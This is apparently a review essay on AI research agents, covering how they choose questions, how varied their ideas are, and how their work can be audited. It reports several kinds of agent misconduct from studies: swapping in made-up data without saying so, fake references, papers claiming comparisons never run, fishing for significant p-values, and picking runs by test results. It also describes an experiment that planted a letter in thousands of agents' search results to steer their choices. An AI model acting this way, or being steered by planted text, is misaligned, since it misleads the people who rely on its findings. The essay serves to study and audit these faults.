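In every TasteVal task, the agent received a problem, a measure of success and a quick, reliable way to score its attempts. It decided what to try but never chose the topic. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal therefore doesn't show whether an agent would pick a problem worth solving.

They did remove some of this help in versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, chance could explain either drop. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so these figures understate how the models would compare with experts under the same conditions. Both models usually created their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0 often built them from public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden data looked like. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its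 training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

High scores also didn't require new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access sort 540 of the agents' final submissions by originality. Some followed existing recipes, some combined published components, and a few changed a component substantially. None contained a component missing from the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the tasks may not have called for new components.

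A model's judgment of originality also needs some caution. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different judgments.

### Choosing the question

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested whether models can come up with good questions as well as good studies. For their benchmark, SnyderBench, they asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts, and together they produced over 260 usable proposals in total. As examples of good work, the models received summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisers.

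The graders, language models and PhD candidates in American politics, compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper without knowing which was which. They judged the designs by which study would answer its own question more convincingly, and the value of the questions by which study would teach us more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder only 9% of the time. Early models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states differ in many other ways. Almost all the frontier models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule divides people into groups, much as random assignment would. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports a 93% win rate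 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The models did much worse on the value of their questions. According to 杨, only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder, and no OpenAI model won even half of its comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than some less capable models.

Snyder's papers were highly cited work from a long career, whereas the models' proposals were not chosen as their best. This makes the models' success on design more impressive and their failure on questions less serious. But the graders judged only the written designs, so a proposal can win even if the data needed to carry it out don't exist.

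One reading of these results is that models lack judgement about what is worth studying. They had examples of good questions, but their own questions mostly didn't improve, even though their designs improved greatly.

Alternatively, there may be no stable standard to meet, since the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. The graders didn't know who had written each question, although the style may have given them clues. This makes the results hard to explain by Hall and Myers's suggestion that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it.

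Disagreement over individual pairs also doesn't prove that the graders had no preference in common. Suppose two graders each prefer Snyder's question 60% of the time, but on pairs that have nothing to do with each other. They will agree on

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

of the pairs, hardly more than if they had tossed coins, even though both favour Snyder overall. If all the judgements really were coin tosses, the models would win about half their comparisons. Most won fewer, so at least some graders seem to have favoured something in Snyder's questions. Those may have been mainly the AI graders, whose shared tastes needn't match anyone else's.

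Evidence from another field suggests that some disagreement comes from hasty reading. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a model, discuss them in pairs and then revise their ratings. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that the researchers were strongly confident about. Some had misread a proposal the first time. Persuasion can't explain the increase, because the calculation compared people who had not talked to each other.

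For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different ratings. They estimate that researchers agree on such pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60%. This partly supports both readings: researchers share a standard when the difference between proposals is large, and models don't yet match it. But the ratings covered whole proposals, including their methods, so they are weaker evidence of the value of a question by itself. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals responded to different research prompts. Choosing between those proposals is more like choosing a question.

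Repeating SnyderBench with a discussion stage could help distinguish between the interpretations. If the graders came to agree and still preferred Snyder's questions, that would be strong evidence that the models lacked judgement.

### Runs that settle early

Even with a clear goal and a reliable score, an agent may miss much better solutions because it keeps working on its first ideas. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, a study led by researchers at Meta, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between the variety of an agent's ideas and its success. They examined 11,000 runs on 75 machine-learning competitions and recorded which kinds of model each agent planned to build in its first few attempts. They measured the variety of these plans as Shannon entropy, in bits.

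Agents with more varied plans won more medals (a correlation of 0.57). However, agents built on stronger language models also had more varied plans, so the variety may not have caused the success. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions, telling some agents to come up with similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

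About half of this drop came from two competitions in which the agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, failed to get it working and ran out of time. Other agents sometimes failed with it too, but then succeeded with something else. In those competitions, variety protected agents against plans they couldn't carry out, which should matter less as agents get better at coding. *FML-bench* (2025) found that agents that explored more widely tended to do better when all the agents ran on the same language model, but that variety was not decisive when the agent design stayed the same and the model changed.

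Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, studied much longer runs, some lasting several days. In one programming contest, eight runs of the same agent ended with scores from 68 to 100, and large gaps remained even after a lot of extra computing. To find out whether the runs were trying different approaches, they had a language model compare descriptions of the programs, without scores, and mapped the programs so that similar approaches were close together. Each run tended to stay in one region of the map, which the researchers call an idea basin.

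The map is only a summary of a model's judgements, but it correctly predicted 85% of the comparisons that were not used to draw it, compared with 50% for guessing. The basins were less distinct on a scheduling task, where they overlapped and runs moved freely between them.

Fork-and-flush is a way of getting out of a basin:

1. Four agents start from scratch, and the one with the best score continues alone.
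2. After a third of the budget, four new agents each receive a copy of its files but none of its conversation. Each works with about 6% of the total budget, and the best one continues.
3. The same thing happens after two-thirds of the budget.

Cai and colleagues tried this on 13 tasks, including packing shapes into a rectangle and locating a source of groundwater pollution from well readings. They rescaled the scores so that 0 was the worst result on a task and 1 the best. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78. A single long run averaged 0.47, and the best of four shorter runs averaged 0.54 with the same total budget.

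On 11 of the tasks, they also tested the two parts of the method separately:

| | Keep the conversation | Clear the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with one agent | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Branch into four and keep the best | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Clearing the conversation without branching raised the average score on six tasks and lowered it on five. Branching makes clearing less risky because the agent can discard the attempts that go badly. In one run on the packing task, three of the four new agents stayed close to the old approach. The fourth moved to a very different one with its first submission and finished at 93.9, compared with a typical single-run score of 84.6.

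It makes sense that a fresh conversation would help, since Xiao and Yu found that a record of failed searches kept agents searching in the same direction. Telling an agent to change direction seems to help less. In each later round, two of the four new agents were told to pick a different approach, and they produced the winner in 81 of 178 rounds, slightly less than half. They may have ignored the instruction, or tried something new that needed more than 6% of the budget to show results. Fork-and-flush can still discard a good idea that is slow to show results.

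The method did worse than a single run on one task, which involved breaking encryption. Single runs solved about 155 of 200 problems on average, compared with 145 for fork-and-flush. Clearing the conversation and branching also each lowered the result on its own, so this task may have rewarded persistence. Most of the averages come from only five runs of fork-and-flush per task, and some of those runs differed greatly.

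Stronger models may not remove this variation between runs. In a separate test with logic puzzles of different sizes, runs gave similar results when the puzzles were very easy or far too hard for the model, and varied most on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. Cai and colleagues expect researchers to keep giving agents problems at the edge of their ability, where results vary most.

### Better ideas that nobody tried

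A run that finished at 68 in the programming contest looks poor only because another run reached 100. If all eight runs had got stuck near the same solution, comparing them would not have revealed the problem. TasteVal has the same limitation, because an agent can beat the experts even when both miss a much better solution.

One way to check whether agents miss good ideas is to start with an idea that people have already found and see whether agents find anything as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The test used a method for training a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes, taken from a paper that the agents' models had never seen. The agents could use any approach, but their best results achieved only 15% of the human-designed method's improvement. An agent could truthfully report such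 a result as progress, and its score alone would not show how much more was possible. The test covers only one method so far, and it can detect a missed idea only if someone else has already found it.

A missed question is harder to detect, because answers to different questions can't be scored on the same scale. In the example task from TasteVal, the score rewards a model for predicting clean web text equally well in nine languages, including Zulu. An agent could achieve an excellent score without asking whether the model is useful to Zulu speakers.

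## What large numbers of agents choose to study

Although nobody can list the questions an agent never thought of, researchers can collect thousands of the ideas that agents do propose and measure how varied they are. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that they have to examine the ideas together because each of a thousand ideas may seem new compared with the literature even if all of them follow the same few templates. The usual novelty checks miss this repetition because they compare an idea with past papers but not with the agent's other ideas.

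### Measuring the spread of ideas

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. In each run, an agent read the titles and abstracts of five related papers and proposed a new study. In the simplest of the five agent designs, a language model proposed an idea in one step. The other four could search for more papers and refined their ideas through self-criticism, separate planning stages, discussion between agents or tournaments. All the agents were told to be original. In one design, the idea had to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

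Tang and Yang had a language model reduce every idea and every human paper to its research question and method, so that differences in format would matter less. An embedding model then turned each summary into a long list of numbers, which gives it a direction in a space with many dimensions. Summaries with similar meanings point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between two of them, their cosine distance is

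d = 1 − cos θ,

which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for directions at right angles.

Exploration breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area. Three ideas with pairwise distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have a breadth of 0.6. Exploration distance is how far an idea has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, Tang and Yang averaged the directions of the five starting papers and measured the cosine distance from that average to the idea. They also checked how many of a field's frontier keywords the ideas covered. Frontier keywords are the 10% of keywords that appeared most often in the field's papers the following year.

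| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Next year's frontier keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The human papers in the first row are the starting papers. In the other two rows, they are later papers that cite at least one of them.

The agents' ideas were closer together than the human papers in 11 of the 12 fields, and in mathematics they were about as spread out as the human papers. In all 12 fields, the agents' ideas stayed closer to the starting papers than the human papers did and covered fewer frontier keywords.

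The gap in breadth between agents and people is consistent but small. Measured as an angle, breadth is roughly 64° for agents and 66° for people, while distance is roughly 47° for agents and 54° for people. Mixing agents doesn't close the gap in breadth. Ideas from two different models or agent designs were on average only about 0.57 apart.

The agents mostly kept the research questions of their starting papers and changed the methods. A language model compared each idea with its five starting papers and classified 90.4% of the ideas as having a new method, but only 10.5% as having a new research question. New questions were more common in sociology and business. Tang and Yang give no comparable figures for human papers, so it isn't clear that people who started from the same five papers would have asked new questions more often.

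### How much the task explains

Some of this narrowing may come from the task. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie somewhere between them, so such ideas will tend to vary less than the papers themselves. If papers were scattered along a line with a variance of 1, the averages of five unrelated papers would have a variance of 1/5. The five papers in Tang and Yang's study were related, so the effect would be weaker, but it would exist even if the agents had no favourite topics. The human papers in the distance comparison were also less constrained. A later paper counts if it cites just one of the five, perhaps for a laboratory technique, so its subject may be different. A fairer test would also ask people for an idea based on the same five papers.

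A set of ideas can move further from its starting papers without becoming more varied. Agent Laboratory, the design based on discussion, came closest to matching people on distance (0.382) but had the lowest breadth of the five designs (0.541). Its instructions, apparently written for computer science, told agents in every field to specify which machine-learning models they would use. This may have made plans about parasites or wastewater less like their starting papers and more like one another.

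The keyword measure is ambiguous because it defines the frontier as whatever becomes most popular. An agent that covers little of the frontier may be missing where the field is going or ignoring a fashion.

The estimate of scientific impact deserves the least weight. New ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang used the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. On this measure the agents scored 0.387 and people 0.492. But when they tried the method on human papers, its predictions correlated only weakly (0.155) with the papers' actual citations. The agents' overall score is also lower than that of any of the five designs (0.411 to 0.427), which is hard to explain.

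Four of the five language models were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for about 1% of the runs, all of which started from papers published in 2022. Its ideas did not fall short in estimated impact, but they had the lowest breadth of any model (0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers). Stronger models may still explore more widely, but the results from the only strong model in the study don't support this.

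### Bridges and missing nulls

Distances between texts don't show what the ideas have in common. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared the kinds of ideas that people and models have. For each of 11,683 published papers, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, then gave summaries of those earlier papers to nine language models to generate ideas from. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the ideas, human and model, by the gap they addressed and the approach they took.

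Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas but only 5.1% of the human ones. People more often tried to explain something, measure it, or find out where it fails. The models had instructions to look for gaps across the papers, which encourages such connections. Still, a tendency to connect whatever work they are given would help explain why Tang and Yang's agents stayed so close to their starting papers.

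In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted the central puzzle from preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked 26 models to propose hypotheses. Models without a reasoning mode tended to propose similar hypotheses, while reasoning models proposed hypotheses as diverse as those of the human authors. Since the models were given the puzzle, this is evidence that reasoning widens the range of answers to a question, but it doesn't show whether reasoning widens the range of questions models choose. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), however, reports that hypotheses from 12 frontier models from four companies were similar enough that consulting several of them may not bring much variety.

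All of the models that Bao and colleagues tested seldom proposed a null hypothesis, such as "this drug has no effect on that disease", as their actual prediction. People rarely do so either (in 0.8% of papers), but in 90.6% of the cases where a paper had proposed one, no model did. An agent can still discover that an effect is absent by testing for its presence, but it is less likely to start a project because it suspects that a widely accepted effect doesn't exist.

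### When every agent takes its favourite

Agents have a reason to propose different things when they start from different papers, but not when they are copies of a few models facing the same open field. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 frontier agents each choose their own AI safety project. Their choices were about as concentrated as if only 60 projects had existed, all equally popular. When the agents drew at random from their own weighted lists of options, the equivalent number rose to about 890.

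The second figure can exceed the number of agents because it measures how rarely two agents choose the same project. Two agents that pick at random from N equally good projects will pick the same one with probability 1/N. A group of 120 agents contains 7,140 pairs, so about 119 pairs would share a project if N were 60, and about eight would if N were 890.

The draw works like this:

1. The agent divides the field into five to ten distinct options and lists two or three example projects under each.
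2. It gives each option a weight according to how much promising work the examples suggest. It doesn't lower the weight of an option that seems crowded.
3. It draws one option with a random-number generator. Language models can't choose reliably at random in their heads, which fits with the preference for whole numbers in Cang's trials.
4. It divides the chosen option into narrower ones and repeats the process until it reaches a single question that it could begin to test with one experiment.

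Agents that listed their options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help at all. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose two agents write the same list of three options and give them weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If both take their favourite, they always clash. If both draw, they clash with probability

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345,

and after three rounds with similar weights, they reach the same project only about 4% of the time. Writing a list makes an agent aware of alternatives but doesn't change its ranking of them, and copies of a model tend to share that ranking.

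The draw sometimes sends an agent to a project that the agent considers second-best. Averroes Labs could not measure how much is lost this way. Whether the draw is worthwhile depends on how many other agents are choosing. Suppose there are ten projects worth 7 points on average, the best is worth 10, and a second agent on the same project adds nothing. Ten agents that all choose the best project produce 10 points between them. If each draws evenly from the ten, they will cover about 6.5 different projects on average and produce about 46 points. But an agent working alone would expect only 7 points from the draw instead of 10. In practice, a second agent often adds something, since it may catch the first one's mistakes.

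The draw spreads agents only over the projects they think of, so a project that no agent would list remains unexplored. Fantl says that people spread out far more than agents do, and part of that difference may come from what people and agents put on their lists.

Fantl then tried to get agents to adopt the method without anyone telling them to. Averroes Labs wrote a letter to autonomous researchers, inserted a link to it into the search results of about 5,300 agents, and tested some 50 versions of it. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that ran the draw from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. But in 221 attempts, OpenAI's agents never opened the letter while doing a literature review.

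The letter's advice is harmless, but the same technique could presumably steer many agents towards one topic instead of spreading them out. Fujimura found that one or two sentences in an agent's instructions were associated with large shifts in its questions. A web page may also be able to shift an agent's questions, even if nobody on the project has read it.

### A society of 936 agents

Between August and November 2026, agents in 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks reading, discussing and reviewing one another's research. The company alphaXiv led the project and described it in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*. The 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Their subjects ranged from machine learning to solar physics and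 checks of medical research (בליזובסקי, 2026, *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*).

People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, and were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The project is therefore evidence about which questions and tests agents choose within a topic, but not about which topics they would choose on their own.

The agents were good at finding errors when they looked at the code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal. When its referees stopped working for lack of credit, the agent serving as editor read the programs behind three submissions and within 15 minutes had found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answers it was meant to work out, another gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another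 agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, its reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

Referees that read only the text were less useful. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the limitation. Agents also often misinterpreted null results. Of 552 abstracts that reported one, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Many of the agents ran on the same family of models, so they shared blind spots.

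For one of their two measures of novelty, the researchers matched 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months, removed the authors' names, and had two Gemini models rate both sets on a 10-point scale. The agents' studies scored about two points higher for rigour and for keeping claims in line with the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

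These ratings are weak evidence in either direction. In another part of the project, all 21 set-ups in which a model judged papers from the text alone failed a simple scrambled-text check. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges agreed only weakly with scientists about hypotheses and rated AI-generated ones as more novel than the authors' own. If the Gemini judges had the same bias, the real gap in novelty would be larger than 0.39.

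The second comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, which was the agents' largest line of research. Of 166 human papers on the subject, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The agents usually diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves and went no further.

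The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, whose reviewers look for new methods that beat old ones, while the agents' studies had passed no such filter. This must explain some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. The difference is large, and Tang and Yang's agents proposed new methods nine times out of ten, though nobody had filtered their ideas for quality either. Perhaps agents find it easier to propose a new method than to make one work. Rewards may also have mattered, since the society gave negative results as much credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

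Contact between agents did not obviously broaden their research. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. O'Brien's simulated researchers similarly lost diversity when they shared an adviser.

### People who choose with AI

There is much more evidence about human scientists. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025, and trained a language model to recognise those whose authors had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and began to lead projects 1.37 years earlier.

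As a group, however, they studied a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues placed the papers in an embedding space and measured how far the outermost paper in each batch lay from the batch's centre. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that people worked on the same popular subjects without building on each other's results.

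These findings are about people, who chose their own topics and used AI as a tool. Most of the period studied predates modern language models, and common tools included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and that popularity and funding explained little of this pattern. A scientist who works where data are plentiful is making a different kind of choice from 120 copies of a few models that all rank the same project first. Both effects could occur together in agents, since an agent with a computer but no laboratory depends on existing data even more than a scientist does.

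The study also can't show that AI made science narrower. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish causation, and scientists in data-rich fields may have had more reason to adopt AI. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total, and if they added to other research instead of replacing it, they could be narrower than the rest without narrowing science as a whole.

Human researchers also converge on the same approaches, even without agents. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint on computer science which suggests that major breakthroughs draw researchers towards the winning approach and away from others. Human research is a useful baseline for judging agents, but it doesn't show how widely people or agents should explore.

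### Old questions, new answers

Research that stays close to what people already know can be valuable. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work may help scientists replicate results and reach solid, practical solutions to central problems. A good replication keeps to the original question, and the first laboratory in the agent society owed its high ratings to replication.

The most impressive results of 2026 came from questions that people had asked long before. AI has now proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century statement about the distribution of prime numbers. A computer has checked the proof, but nobody yet understands it, and Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that mathematicians are organising a joint project to extract a version that people can read. AI did not need to judge what was worth studying, because the problem was already famous.

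In mathematics and the natural sciences, Tang and Yang's agents almost always kept an existing question and proposed a new method. That is a poor way to open up a field, but it is what a famous open problem needs. Similarly, the newest models on SnyderBench designed better studies than a leading scholar but mostly failed to ask better questions. For now, the obvious way to divide the work is for people to supply the questions and agents to look for the answers.

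Agents that rely on people for their questions can only answer ones that people have thought of and are willing to share. The mathematician Terence Tao warns, in remarks quoted on a weblog by the software developer Simon Willison, that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. Tao fears that researchers will respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. These agents would then have fewer good questions to work on.

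## Auditing the questions an agent asked and those it left out

Human researchers rarely write down every analysis they tried or every idea they dropped. An AI agent's log can record most of this automatically, so an auditor can compare what the agent did with what it reported. Logs make faults easier to find, but auditors still miss many, and some faults show up only when the auditor runs the agent again.

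### Four faults in two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems from 2025 that can take a project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task that neither system could know from its training. In it, a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. They then gave the systems a chance to commit each of four faults.

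To test whether the systems chose unsuitable benchmarks, they had each system pick four of 20 datasets. The systems could infer a dataset's difficulty from the best previous score on it, but not from its name. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty, but 82% of the time it took the first four datasets on the list.

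Data leakage means letting a program learn from the data meant for its final test. Luo and colleagues made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a program that hadn't learned from the test data should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 learned from the test data in its 20 runs. But Agent Laboratory twice replaced the data with a smaller sample or made-up data, and The AI Scientist v2 did so five times. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention this, and three of the runs reported perfect accuracy.

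In the test for misuse of metrics, the systems could choose between two equally sensible measures of success, one of which would look worse because of errors planted in the labels. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure came first in its instructions. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked the more flattering measure.

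The clearest fault was choosing the best runs by their final test results. Each system has a scoring step that picks the most promising of several experiments. Luo and colleagues gave this step five experiments whose ranking was the same on the training data, the validation data (used to compare versions during development) and the final test. They then reversed the ranking on the final test only. A system that ignored the test results would have made the same choices as before.

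| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in development, original test results | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in development, reversed test results | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development, original test results | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in development, reversed test results | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Luo and colleagues then had an AI auditor look for each fault in 200 projects. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the log and code.

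| Fault | Accuracy, paper only | Accuracy, with log and code | False alarms, paper only | False alarms, with log and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 56% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best runs | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25% | 27% |

For best-run reporting, the log and code raised the share of faulty projects that the auditor caught from 32% to 67%, but they didn't reduce false alarms. If only one project in ten had this fault, the auditor would flag about 31 of every 100, and about seven of those would be faulty.

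Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand and changed the code and logs to match. Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also an old model now.

### Reviewers who can open the files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three newer agents write 117 computer science papers in a set-up called ResearchArena. An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). Reviewers that could also open the agents' files scored all three agents' papers lower, by 0.42 to 0.86 points. Some of this drop may come from the change of reviewer, since the three agents did the second round of reviews.

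The researchers' own inspection of the files is stronger evidence. The table shows the share of each agent's 39 papers with each problem.

| Problem | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Fake or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

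Kimi Code sometimes reported comparisons it had never run, and a reader could not have known this from the paper alone. The plans also help find questions that an agent thought of but didn't ask, such as a comparison it planned but never wrote the code for. Codex's papers were the most faithful to their files, but many described only small pilot studies, so an agent can report its work honestly and still ask too few questions.

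Auditors can have the files and still miss evidence that is hard to find. In a test that *DiscoveryAgent* describes, a coding agent's report no longer included a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was still in the log, but it was scattered across separate experiments, and all three AI auditors missed it.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links claims to the sources, code and experiments behind them. When the researchers audited its work on three subjects, they found unresolved mismatches at rates of 3.6% to 16.7%, lower than for any of three other systems. The links seem to help, although the researchers were testing their own system.

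### Searching for a significant result

A result can be faulty even when the files behind it contain no errors. Someone analysing a dataset has to decide which outcome to study, whom to include and which other factors to adjust for. An agent can try hundreds of reasonable combinations of these choices and report the one with the lowest p-value.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested agents on simulated trials of a job-support programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, after 6 and 12 months. The agents could explore the data freely and were asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would be significant in 5% of trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna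 in 98%.

An agent that tested all 18 measurements and reported the best would find a significant result about 60% of the time if the measurements were independent. Reaching 98% takes about 76 independent tests, so Luna must also have searched among subgroups or other choices. When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on new data, only 4% to 6% were significant. The analyses were therefore sound, and the search had produced the false findings.

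Opus, Sonnet and Sol usually adjusted for the number of tests somewhere in their reports, typically counting more than 300, but none gave the adjusted p-value as its main result. Sol's counts also varied widely, from 12 to 1,252 tests across its analyses of 200 shuffled versions of another dataset. An auditor should therefore count the tests in the log instead of relying on the agent's total.

The request for a compelling finding surely encouraged the search, but agents don't always respond to such pressure. When Sonnet 5.5 analysed data from a famous study of the minimum wage, it refused to lead with the most significant result. It had looked at about 30 results, but its choice of analysis didn't measurably depend on them.

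*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that agents that claimed to find effects in data with none had often misread the p-values or relied on the most significant of several models. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes real users who wanted favourable results from A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some asked the agent to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended tricks such as leaving out unfavourable days.

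Reviewers seldom notice this kind of search in a finished report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models and reported one. Agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of the 160 reports passed an AI review of their methods. Most human reviewers also approved 31 of the 40 reports they checked.

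The logs show how the differences arose. Both sides began with nearly identical results and gradually moved towards different kinds of analysis. At the end, they also tended to report a model that suited their assigned belief. An auditor who checked only whether the agent had reported a typical result from its search would miss the bias in the search itself.

Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration test and found the same effect in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not in Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Luna is the agent that reported a significant effect in 98% of the trials where none existed, so a model that passes one audit may fail another.

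An agent can also change its verdict without changing its analysis much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. With neutral instructions, it concluded that the hypothesis was supported in two of 20 runs. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20, although its estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose only from three to five.

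Having an agent state beforehand what would count as support may offer little protection if it writes that rule after receiving a biased instruction. Under the biased instruction, only eight of Claude Code's 20 plans included such a rule. Eighteen of the 20 runs declared support, so at least six of the eight with a rule did. It therefore seems safer for the overseer to write the rule.

### Running the agent again

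An auditor can reset an agent and have it repeat the project with no memory of the first attempt, which is impossible with a human researcher. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, p.
2. The auditor draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the agent's final analysis on each. A sample is favourable if its p-value is no higher than p.
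3. Fresh copies of the agent each do the whole project on one of these samples. Let a₁ be the share that choose the original analysis when the sample is favourable, and a₀ the share that choose it when the sample isn't.
4. The corrected p-value is

p a₁ / [p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀].

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often for favourable samples and for the others, the p-value stays the same. In Luna's analysis of the minimum-wage data, the p-value was 0.025. Fresh copies of the agent chose the same analysis for 12.6% of favourable samples and 7.2% of the others, which raises the p-value to 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of reruns, it could be as high as 0.052.

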